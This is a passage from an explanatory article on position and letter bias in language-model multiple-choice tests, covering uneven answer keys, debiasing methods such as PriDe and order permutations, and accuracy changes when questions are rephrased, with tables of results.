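| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

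They conclude that larger models have less bias. The smallest model was clearly more biased than the rest, but when the models answered immediately, Qwen3 235B did worse than Qwen3 8B. Asking for reasoning had a more consistent effect, keeping the gap at about 5 points or less for every model as long as the prompt had no examples. In 2023, the same request had barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and telling it that the options were in random order had barely helped either.

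The English results understate how large the gap can be in other languages. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3 32B's was 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 4 points in all five languages. Each of the other languages had only 1,425 questions, few enough for chance to explain a gap of 2 points but not one of 20.

Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length as nearly immune. Their evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with. Ok and colleagues tested three newer OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions with one-letter replies, and also asked the questions a second time in the same order. Two of the models changed their answers about as often when the order stayed the same as when it changed:

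| Model | Same order again | New order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

None of the three models showed a detectable preference for a letter. Ordinary randomness can matter as much as the order of the options for models like these on a test of this difficulty.

Order can still affect the choice in harder comparisons. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects, though when it chose correctly in one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92.0% of the time. Several models also had longer reasoning and lower confidence when the original came second. So a model that can find the flaw can still choose differently when the designs are swapped.

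Reasoning can make position bias worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on choices with no right answer. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias rose in three of them. In the fourth, it reversed direction and became larger than before. Without a right answer to work towards, the models may use their reasoning to justify whichever option they already leaned towards.

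Option order may also affect scores on longer lists. *ABCD* (2026) found that many models did best on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, when the options were in their published order, and that moving the correct answer even slightly lowered their scores a lot. The paper attributes this to positional bias. Another possible explanation is that the models saw the published version in training.

### When the answer key is uneven

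A model's tendency to pick A helps on some questions and hurts on others when the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, but it can raise or lower the overall score when they are not.

Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and picks A whenever it doesn't know. It scores 70% if A is correct on 25% of the questions, 76% if A is correct on 40%, and 64% if A is correct on 10%. The usual correction for guessing would turn the last two scores into 68% and 52%, although the model knows 60% of the answers each time.

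In the judges' exam, 28.9% of the right answers are at A and 21.5% at D. When Ovcharov hid the questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time and scored 29.2% on the filtered set. Choosing letters at the same rates regardless of content would have scored 28.7%, so the result is weak evidence that the model could recognise right answers. Ovcharov corrected for this by putting the right answer at each letter in turn. If a model ignores the content, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, so their average is 25% however strongly it prefers one letter.

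A balanced key, with the right answers spread evenly across the letters, protects the overall score fairly well against a model's preference for some letters. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D, but its key was roughly balanced, and the score from a single run came very close to the average of four runs in which each question's right answer appeared once at each letter. The key may need checking for balance when a model writes the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Llama models tended to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B, and nearly all the models rarely put it at D.

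### Remedies and what they cost

The most thorough remedy is to ask each question in every order and average the probabilities that each option's text receives. With n options this takes n! runs, which is 24 for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. Zheng and colleagues therefore use cyclic orders, which need only n runs and still show every option once at every letter. On the radiator question, heat has the highest average probability because it ranked second in every order where it lost, while each other option did well only when it was listed first.

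A stricter rule gives credit only if the model is right in every order. A model that always answers A then scores zero, and one that guesses at random gets all four orders right only 0.4% of the time. The rule requires the same n runs, but it also penalizes errors that have nothing to do with order. With four orders, a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each run would pass only 89% of the questions.

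Zheng and colleagues' own method, PriDe, is much cheaper. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two things:

P(observed letter) ∝ P(prior for the letter) × P(belief in the option's text)

The prior is the probability the model gives a letter regardless of the answer text beside it, and it includes preferences for both letters and positions. It can be estimated by taking about 5% of the questions, asking each with its options in every cyclic order, and averaging the logarithms of each letter's probability. Each answer text appears once beside each letter, so the texts contribute equally to all the averages, and any differences between the averages come from the prior.

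Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives label A a probability of 0.75 and label B 0.25. After the option texts swap places, it gives A 0.43 and B 0.57. Averaging the logarithms of each label's two probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities and taking the square root, which gives about 0.57 for A and 0.38 for B. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives a prior of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B.

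The tester then averages the priors from the sample and divides them out of the remaining questions, each of which needs only one run. Here is an invented example with four options:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Observed divided by prior | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

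The correction changes the answer from A to B. A had the highest probability, but it was slightly below this model's average for A, while B's was above its average. B could overtake A only because A was less than 1.6 times as probable as B (0.40 divided by 0.25). In real tests, too, the correction mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, usually to its second choice. More answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

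PriDe needs probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo returned only text, so Zheng and colleagues had to approximate them by sampling 100 answers. PriDe also assumes that one prior suits all the remaining questions. Fei and colleagues' model of wrong answers makes a similar assumption, with a position term for each language model.

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with another cheap method, which asks each question in one order and its reverse and multiplies the two probabilities for each text. These are averages for open models on tests with at least three options. The number of runs assumes four options:

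| Method | Runs per question | Accuracy range as the key moves | Pairs of models that change rank | Change in accuracy | Change in share with the same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 1.15 | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and reverse | 2 | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Both | just over 2 | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

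PriDe makes the flipped answers less lopsided but removes few of them, so models change rank just as often. Using the reverse order removes about a third of the flips but leaves any preference shared equally by mirrored letters, such as one for A and D over B and C. The last column shows that many answers stop flipping when the model settles on a wrong one, so consistency alone is not enough to judge a remedy.

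A majority vote over several option orders works without the model's probabilities. With three orders, the accuracy of *PageRecall*'s system rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but that gain came from two corrected answers. Alzahrani and colleagues instead recommend listing the options, scoring the text of each one, and dividing the score by the text's length. This reduced the bias in their tests but didn't remove it, and it brings back the problems of length and wording that affect cloze scoring.

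### Changing the form of the question

None of these remedies deals with a question's phrasing. Takizawa, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025), in *MCQFormatBench*, took 600 MMLU questions and rewrote each in other forms. For example, one item said that the ___ is the least developed area of the brain at birth, and the options were four parts of the brain. In the new version, the stem was "Which of the following is correct?" and each option was a complete sentence. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent, with five worked examples in the prompt:

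| Model | Original | Options shuffled | Numbers for letters | Question rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.2 | 80.7 | 79.7 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.5 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 50.3 | 47.5 | 50.2 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 |

Rewriting the questions often lowered accuracy as much as shuffling did, or more. A random shuffle hardly changes average accuracy, even when it changes many individual answers, so even a small drop from rewriting could match it. GPT-4 did better on the rewritten questions, perhaps partly because the marking program took the first letter in its reply as its answer, which may have suited some question forms better than others.

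The average also obscures the worst case, in which turning gaps into complete sentences lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 70.5% to 64.5% and Llama 3 70B's from 90.0% to 87.0%. The new options are longer, but a control experiment indicated that length explained only part of the loss. The task also changes slightly, because the model has to compare four full statements instead of completing one.

Takizawa and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt such as "73% of people believe that B is correct". Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 47.2%, while its instruction-tuned version lost less than 2 points. Unlike the order of the options, a popular opinion is some evidence, but it shouldn't outweigh what the model has learned about the subject.
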